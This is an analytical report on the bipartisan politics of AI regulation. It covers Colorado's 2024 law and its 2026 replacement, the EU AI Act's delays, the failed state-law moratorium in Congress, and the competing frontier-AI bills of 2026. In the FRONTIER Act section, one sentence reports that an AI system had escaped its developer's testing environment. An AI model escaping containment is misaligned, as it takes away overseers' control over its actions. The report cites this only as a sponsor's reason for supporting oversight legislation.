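In Idaho, the debate over a 2019 bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial shifted from racial bias to transparency. Supporters first argued that the software could bring racial bias into those decisions. Opponents denied this or called the danger theoretical. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead, saying that "we need to see inside the black box". After the bill narrowly left committee, legislators removed the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect how it works. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

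In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it contained no enforcement provisions and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water".

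In Colorado, witnesses seem to have influenced whether AI bills won votes from both parties. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition was stricter, yet it won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, opposed it.

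That bill covered schools as well as the police, which took it partly out of crime policy, where the parties have fixed positions. Similarly, Idaho legislators who had resisted a bill as a criminal justice measure became interested in it as a way to address government use of AI after a witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

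The case studies cannot show how much each trigger matters, because Colorado's two bills differed in technology, industry, witnesses and policy area, and the researchers studied only bills that became law. They also found that agreement can come from self-interest. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting Idaho's bill. Its members lose business when courts release more people without bail, and the software could make such releases easier.

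The changes that kept both parties' support also altered what the laws did. Idaho's final law, for example, no longer required anyone to check for bias. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on mild measures is partly a "pseudo-consensus." Republicans may accept a duty to notify people because it heads off stricter rules, and Democrats may accept it because they hope to add stricter rules later. A Democrat in Illinois warned that notification alone could fail to stop discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

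### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 205, which the legislature passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that help make consequential decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both developers, who make the systems, and deployers, such as the employers and banks that use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to review each system every year, assess its impact, tell people when it played a substantial part in a decision, and let them correct their data and appeal.

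Colorado's AI law was less partisan than its list of sponsors suggests. All nine sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). But the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the bill to a workgroup of about 30 state lawmakers from both parties, organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The House passed it by 41 to 22, with about six Democrats joining most Republicans in opposition. The Senate passed it by 28 to 7, with six Republicans in favour and six Republicans and one Democrat against.

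Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, the main author of Colorado's bill, worked with a Connecticut senator on matching bills that they hoped other states or Congress would copy. Then Connecticut's governor threatened a veto. Rodriguez continued, although the administration of Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, wanted a task force instead of a law. *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), from The Sum & Substance, a news site that the state's Chamber of Commerce publishes, reports that Polis feared a "complex compliance regime" that would put off new companies, while the attorney general's office thought the bill had too few safeguards. The state's main labour federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO, also testified against it.

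Polis signed the bill anyway. He, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser then promised in a joint letter to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

### Two years of failed repairs

Rodriguez led a task force to fix the law in time for the 2025 session, but so few participants supported the result that he killed his own bill. In a special session that August, lawmakers announced a deal, but lobbyists defeated it within half a day. The main dispute was over who should be liable when an AI system discriminates, for example the bank that uses it or the company that built it. The legislature agreed only to delay the law until the end of June 2026.

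In October 2025 Polis convened a new working group of business, technology, education, labour and consumer representatives, which met in private. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes business and technology groups as often taking one side, and civil-rights and labour groups the other. In March 2026 the group unanimously backed a replacement for the 2024 law, but its members agreed less than Polis's announcement implied. *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* (Coltrain and Klamann, 2026) reports that nearly every member also voted for "targeted revisions", and that they did not all want the same ones.

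Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the old law in court on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law. Weiser, whose office was responsible for enforcing the law, had joined in asking for the pause.

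Lawmakers introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 189, on May 1. The Senate passed it by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which start on January 1, 2027:

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
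| Checking systems | Impact assessments and yearly reviews | Neither |
| Reporting | Tell the attorney general about discrimination within 90 days | Developers give deployers technical documentation |
| Telling people | Notice that AI is a substantial factor in a decision | Notice, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Challenging a decision | Correct data; appeal to a human if technically feasible | Correct data; request a meaningful human review |
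| Liability | Not divided between developers and deployers | Rules for dividing fault in discrimination suits |
| Time to fix violations | No guaranteed period | 60 days' notice where a fix is possible, until 2030 |

### Whether wider participation improved the law

Most of the groups that took part preferred the new law to continued stalemate. The Colorado Technology Association's chair called it "more workable than 205", and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado supported it alongside the Chamber of Commerce. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won." Mark Baisley, one of the legislature's most anti-regulation Republicans, was pleased that companies "can live with this".

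Labour was less satisfied with the bill. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* quotes the Colorado AFL-CIO's director, Dennis Dougherty, saying that it might be "the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states. His organisation asked the sponsors to drop the companies' right to fix violations before facing enforcement. The sponsors refused, but the period for fixing violations had already been cut to 60 days from the 90 in the working group's framework. Javier Mabrey, a progressive Democrat, voted for the bill, reasoning that some regulation is better than none, and promised to return in 2027 with a proposal to let consumers sue.

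The most important loss is the impact assessment. According to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), Rodriguez privately tried to restore it but gave up because start-ups and their investors objected and the deal might have collapsed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this the wrong choice because an assessment can catch bias before it harms anyone. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University preferred the new approach. Samuel argued that bias is inherent in human data and that trying to engineer it away would have unintended consequences, so the law should give people an explanation and a remedy.

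An explanation doesn't help much with the kind of discrimination that prompted the 2024 law, however. Suppose a hiring system rejects 60 of 100 qualified women and 40 of 100 equally qualified men. A rejected woman can ask what data the system used and find that all of it is correct. A human reviewer might reverse her rejection, but neither would see the pattern unless somebody compared the two groups. The old law would have made deployers look for such patterns. Critics expected deployers to treat the assessments as paperwork, but the law never took effect, so nobody can know whether they would have.

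In other respects the negotiations probably improved the law. Both attempts in 2025 had failed over liability, and the people whom the rules would affect found a solution that both sides accepted. The replacement divides fault between developers and deployers according to what each did. The labour and consumer coalition praised it for providing a way to hold developers accountable when their products discriminate. Developers must also explain their systems to the deployers who use them instead of to the attorney general, and this change is more likely to prevent misuse.

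Participation made Colorado's law clearer and more acceptable to organised interests, but it also removed the law's main means of preventing discrimination. The weakening also had other causes. Trump's order of December 2025 had singled out the law for criticism, and Polis had wanted lighter rules from the start. Business had a strong reason to settle because the old law was due to take effect in June, which may be why consumer groups got as much as they did.

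The working group represented more interests but left elected legislators little say. Its members repeatedly asked legislators not to amend the bill for fear of upsetting the bargain, and the legislature approved it in eight days of work with few changes. Legislators looking for faults might have exposed weaknesses that the negotiators had agreed not to mention. The process also did not include ordinary citizens like those who had discussed Colorado's law in Stanford's deliberative poll.

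Bargaining has since moved to the attorney general's office, which must write detailed rules. In October 2026 both sides criticised the draft. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the draft go beyond the statute, and asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other advocacy groups complained that the draft would let deployers evade their responsibilities.

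If the start date holds, Colorado's law will still be unusually broad. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares it with California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. The California rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado's law has no exemption for small organisations and also covers tools that only assist a decision, if they materially influence it.

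### Utah, Florida and New York

Colorado's dispute was mostly about discrimination, on which the parties have long disagreed. The parties start out agreeing more on bills about dangerous AI systems and about children, but in Republican-led states that has not been enough to pass them.

In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia and a Republican senator sponsored HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and barred them from punishing whistleblowers. A House committee approved it 8 to 0 on January 27, according to PRIA (2026), a bill-tracking service. On February 12, the White House sent the state's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the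 bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but named no specific fault. The bill never received a final vote.

The memo alone cannot have stopped the bill, because the House had already "circled" it (set it aside) on February 5, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials also spoke to Fiefia several times in the weeks around the memo, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no amendment would satisfy them. Their pressure may have contributed to the delay and certainly made it harder for Republican leaders to bring the bill back.

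When an opponent refuses to discuss amendments, a bill's sponsor loses the benefit of their criticism. If the White House had objected to a definition or a reporting duty, Fiefia could have improved the text or defended it. Some conservatives disagreed with the administration. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the bill created no new agency, did not dictate technical design and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. Conservatives usually object to bills that do these things.

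Florida's bill got further but failed in a similar way. SB 482, which Governor Ron DeSantis backed as an "AI Bill of Rights", would have let parents control their children's use of chatbots, among other protections. The Senate passed it 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026. WUWF (2026) reported that both opponents were Republicans and that one, Erin Grall, had tried to strengthen the bill by requiring parents' permission before pupils used AI teaching tools. In the House, Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said that the federal government should handle AI and cited the White House's position. The bill died there on March 13. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in April and the Senate again passed a bill, but Perez refused to take it up.

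New York, where Democrats control the legislature and the governorship, enacted a law much like the one Utah rejected. The RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2025 it passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, so at most one Republican senator voted against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed only after legislative leaders agreed to cut the maximum fines and bring the text closer to the frontier AI law California had adopted in September.

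The contrast has more to do with who could block each bill than with how many legislators supported it, since Florida's Senate was nearly as united as New York's. Republican leaders in Utah and Florida had reason to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president, while Hochul risked little within her party by defying Trump. But she had to satisfy other critics, including the technology industry, so New York's bill was rewritten in a milder form before it became law, despite its large bipartisan vote.

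Three states are too few to show that party control determines whether such bills become law. They do show that vote counts can mislead, since the official record of Utah's bill lists no opposition.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act passed with a far broader majority than Colorado's 2024 law. On March 13, 2024, the European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The main centre-right, centre-left, liberal and green groups all supported it. The act bans a few uses of AI, regulates general-purpose models, and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and education.

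These duties were due to start in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the first duties for general-purpose models that August. Most rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but companies complained about the cost, and the technical standards for complying were late. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested a delay. The Parliament and the member governments have since agreed to one. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

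Broad support therefore didn't keep the act on schedule. A change of majority didn't cause the delay either, although the usual argument about durability would predict that it did. The European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right, but the groups that had passed the act still held most of the seats. In Colorado, the same party held both chambers and the governorship throughout, and the 2024 law's author sponsored its replacement.

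Timing offers a better explanation. Ragusa found that laws are most vulnerable before people come to depend on them, and nobody depends on a duty that has not started. No rejected job applicant in Denver had yet used the 2024 law's right of appeal, but companies could already estimate what compliance would cost. Both legislatures also set deadlines before anyone had worked out the details, so even supporters had good reasons to ask for more time.

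Colorado's law was weakened more than the EU's. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination, whereas the EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems but kept most of them. The EU act's broader support may have protected its substance. But any EU law is hard to rewrite completely, however popular it was, because amending it takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member governments. A fairer test of whether broad support protects the act will come as the new dates approach, when companies may ask for another delay.

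Legislators who want an AI law to last could start with provisions people can use immediately, such as notice and the right to a human review, and add the more demanding duties once the standards for them exist. Some voters would then already have protections they could lose by the time companies asked for a delay.

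## AI measures in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Colorado and the European Union passed broad AI laws and then struggled to put them into effect. Congress has rarely passed AI laws. Since 2023, its members have produced two long bipartisan studies and many bills, but no law on frontier AI. In that time, two presidents have set and reversed AI policy by executive order.

### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

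In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed an AI working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. That autumn they held nine closed forums with more than 150 company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights advocates.

The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and a national law on data privacy. On regulation, they mostly left questions to committees, such as when the government should require tests of a model before its release. Consumer and civil-rights groups thought this far too weak and published a rival report.

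In February 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to a task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with the California Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. That December the task force published 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and advised Congress to regulate sector by sector and in small steps. It recommended a study of existing rules to help decide whether federal law should override state AI laws. All 24 members could accept that, but it postponed the AI question that has divided Congress most since.

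Few of these recommendations became law. The closest match is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on sexual images, since the senators had asked committees to consider legislation on such images, including deepfakes. Congress has not passed a general privacy law or provided the recommended $32 billion a year.

Other ideas reappeared in a draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists support for two teaching programmes "consistent with recommendations of the House AI Task Force". The draft also includes a national resource that would give researchers computing power and data, which the senators had wanted too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated text from several older bipartisan bills. One of them would codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce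 Department office that tests AI models.

The task force may have mattered more for its effect on its members. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the SAFE AI Act. All four might have taken up AI anyway, because the leaders presumably appointed members who already cared about it.

### Action by executive order

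President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, while the Senate's forums were still under way. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also gave federal agencies dozens of deadlines for other work on AI.

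The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for the developers' reports in September 2024 but never finished them. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

Some of Biden's AI policy outlasted his executive order, so counting surviving orders would understate how much carried over. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order, and the Trump administration kept the institute under a new name, CAISI. Trump's budget office also kept extra checks on federal agencies' riskiest uses of AI. The FRONTIER Act, which has Republican sponsors, uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

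Trump's policy then changed quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. At the start of June, Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the result a de facto licensing regime. He left open whether the decision was wise but objected that officials had improvised it from powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

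By December the White House had gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has been discussing such a requirement since June without voting on it. One-party action has been much faster, and in 2026 it moved towards more oversight. But the next president could drop the deadline as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rule.

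### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to their budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It set no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

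Supporters argued that a start-up could not comply with fifty different sets of rules and that the burden would help China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, compared the plan to Congress's decision to stop states from taxing internet access in the 1990s, when the industry grew.

Democrats objected that consumers and workers would lose protection against discrimination, fraud and unsafe products while Congress offered nothing in return. Republican opponents wanted to protect particular laws and the states' power to write them. Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to stop people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices. On June 3, a bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. Many of them had written the laws it would have suspended. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also wrote to oppose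 it.

To comply with budget reconciliation rules, Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said that almost any child-safety law could fail that test, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later.

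In the early hours of the morning, the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the result is not good evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, the clause had no chance of surviving, and its supporters gained nothing by voting for it.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted a compromise that let states keep laws to shield children or prevent fraud, while Trump objected to safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act. After this attempt failed too, Trump issued the December order against state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that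 again included preemption.

The moratorium's opponents were united enough to block it twice, but they had no common position on what a federal law should require.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz also led the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The act, the most important AI-related law Congress has passed in this period, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, enforces this requirement.

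Even the Take It Down Act, which had almost no opponents, took about eleven months to become law. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it without objection that December. House leaders put it in a year-end spending package, then dropped it when the package fell apart. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, and the House followed in April by 409 to 2. Trump signed it on May 19, after Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

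Free-speech groups accepted the act's aim but criticised its removal system. Anyone can send a request, and the act sets no penalty for a false one and gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal. Platforms risk action by the FTC if they leave an unlawful picture up, but face no liability for deleting a lawful one in good faith. The 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate, so a cautious company will delete first. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the new federal crime, which it had long wanted, but called the removal system open to misuse. Trump gave critics an example before the vote when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

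Supporters reasonably answer that these images spread within hours, so a court order usually comes too late to help the victim. A penalty for knowingly false requests would address much of the objection without delaying genuine requests.

Enforcement of the Take It Down Act has only begun. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and in 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under them. He was also convicted of older offences such as cyberstalking. As with FOSTA, prosecutors already had other laws to use. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up their removal systems, so the removal duty that worried free-speech groups has been in force for about half a year. Judging it would require data on how quickly platforms remove victims' images and how many lawful posts they remove as well. The act's bipartisan origin does not guarantee balanced enforcement, because Trump dismissed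 the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, two months before signing the act.

This law was easy for Congress to pass partly because it places no requirements on companies that train AI models and leaves state laws alone. A companion bill by Dick Durbin, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make and share them, passed the Senate on January 13, 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no further progress on the bill by early August.

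### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill

Bills on frontier AI would impose duties on developers. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an early one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of human control or use in weapons. Developers could not release a model without taking part, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they did. The department would have about a year to draft a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

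Hawley, a populist Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat who favours strong regulation, had both opposed the moratorium, so they did not need to trade away state laws to reach agreement. Their alliance produced a tougher bill than most, and Bullock counts it among the few federal proposals notable for more than being inoffensive. But they had little to offer Republicans who want light regulation, and the Senate has not voted on the bill.

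### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started much further apart. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wanted stronger oversight, and has written that the announcement of Mythos persuaded her to support the bill. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft with two more members from each party. Bullock called it a compromise in the truest sense, meaning that "everyone hates it".

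Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Twice a year, private auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

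California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws, but Bullock argues that federal ones could work better. Illinois makes developers hire auditors but doesn't explicitly give the state power to write rules for those auditors. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors would compete to cause them the least trouble. Under the June draft, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's licence. California's law has a similar gap. Elon Musk's xAI complies with it by publishing a safety plan that Bullock calls cursory, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

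In return, the draft would have blocked for three years every state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted general laws and laws on the use of AI, but Bullock doubts that courts would have read it narrowly. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrode a California ban on selling meat from animals that were unable to walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal rules already cover. By the same reasoning, a state law that requires chatbot companies to protect children might count as regulating development if they could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock expected the draft to override Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as the law that Colorado had passed a few weeks earlier after two years of bargaining.

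Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort overall but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime".

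Bullock judged that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged. States had passed AI laws much more easily than Congress had, so a freeze might leave the country stuck with the rules of 2026 as AI became more dangerous. Bullock suggested a fairer exchange, in which Congress would override state laws on catastrophic risk only where it replaced them with federal rules on the same subject.

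### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan largely adopted that exchange. On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, they and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a rewritten version of the parts that concerned the Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how much had changed:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
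| State laws overridden | All that specifically regulate AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks whether the plan is good enough | Licensed auditors, for all of these developers | Licensed auditors, but only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
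| Power to stop a model | No emergency power | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict it |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal AI law | No protection |
| Jobs, education and research | Two of the draft's four parts | Left out |

The most important addition is the emergency power. An auditor who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after finding danger again. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds.

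Safety advocates would gain a way to stop a dangerous model, and people who distrust federal power would gain protections against it that Anthropic did not have in June. It is less clear whether the clause would have prevented that month's order, because the government might argue that export controls serve a different purpose.

The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Franklin praised it for leaving start-ups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

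Most critics thought the revision helped. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though a flawed one. The quotation comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that naturally leaves out harsher views, but praise from a critic who changed position is better evidence than ordinary praise. Trahan's office also announced the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft's preemption. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the bill's introduction but did not endorse the bill.

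Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also praises the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* for leaving technical standards to the auditors instead of fixing them in law, because best practice will change. According to the official summary, however, the regulator could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the act to dangerous models trained with less computing.

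ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* names other problems. The bill would preempt state laws immediately, although the new market of licensed auditors would take years to set up. The preemption had also become permanent. A plan would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In ARI's view, this standard leaves the first decision about releasing a risky model to companies that profit from releasing it.

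The removal of whistleblower protection drew mixed reactions. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the provision the best designed in the June draft and its omission odd, because the act lets any member of the public report an incident to the regulator but does not protect employees who lose their jobs for doing so. Bullock had thought the provision added little, since it protected only reports of lawbreaking, which state laws already protect. A better version would cover employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

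Outside groups seem to have improved this bill more than the opposing party did. Lawyers and advocates found the weak points in the preemption clause, and the two sponsors had reason to listen because they needed allies. But those allies did not bring in more legislators. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the six members who had released the June draft. Three of Obernolte's five cosponsors are Democrats, close to the even mix that Harbridge-Yong and colleagues associated with success. Even so, the House has taken no recorded action on the bill since sending it to two committees the day it was introduced.

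### Three proposals at the end of 2026

Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking. Two other proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Jacobs, Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a full draft on December 2. The table draws mainly on Hashim and colleagues.

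| Proposal | Sponsors | Who checks the models | Power over release | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Licensed private auditors | Government can block dangerous models | Released without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Licensed private auditors | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

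None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended, and would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, CAISI could forbid a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI systems.

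These are far-reaching powers for a conservative like Maloy to support. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy's reasons, which are clear rules, "an outside set of eyes", and room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Earlier in the year, the White House had opposed such a safeguard in Utah. Republicans had used federalism to argue against the moratorium, and it was now helping to win a Republican's support for a strong federal bill. Still, Maloy is the only Republican among the three sponsors, which is closer to a lone defection than a bipartisan coalition, and the sponsors have yet to show that others would follow.

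Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in April 2027, its main provisions would start in October 2028, and the administration that wrote the detailed rules would have only about three months to enforce them before a new president took office.

### Why there is no frontier AI law yet

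Preemption is the obstacle with the strongest evidence, because the coalition changed each time the preemption clause changed. The broad June version had Obernolte's support but angered most Democrats and safety groups. The narrow July version kept Obernolte's support and won over several of those groups. The latest version satisfies defenders of state laws but no longer has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte may have other reasons for not sponsoring it, but the sequence suggests that he will support federal regulation only if it includes some preemption. Maloy takes the opposite position, so neither broadening nor narrowing the clause would win over every sympathetic Republican.

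Liability has mattered less so far. Obernolte and Trahan mostly avoided it by leaving existing rights to sue in place and relying on fines. It could become a larger problem for the SAFE AI Act, because a company can budget for an audit more easily than for damages caused by something its model did unprompted. In Colorado, two attempts at compromise failed over who should pay for an AI system's faults.

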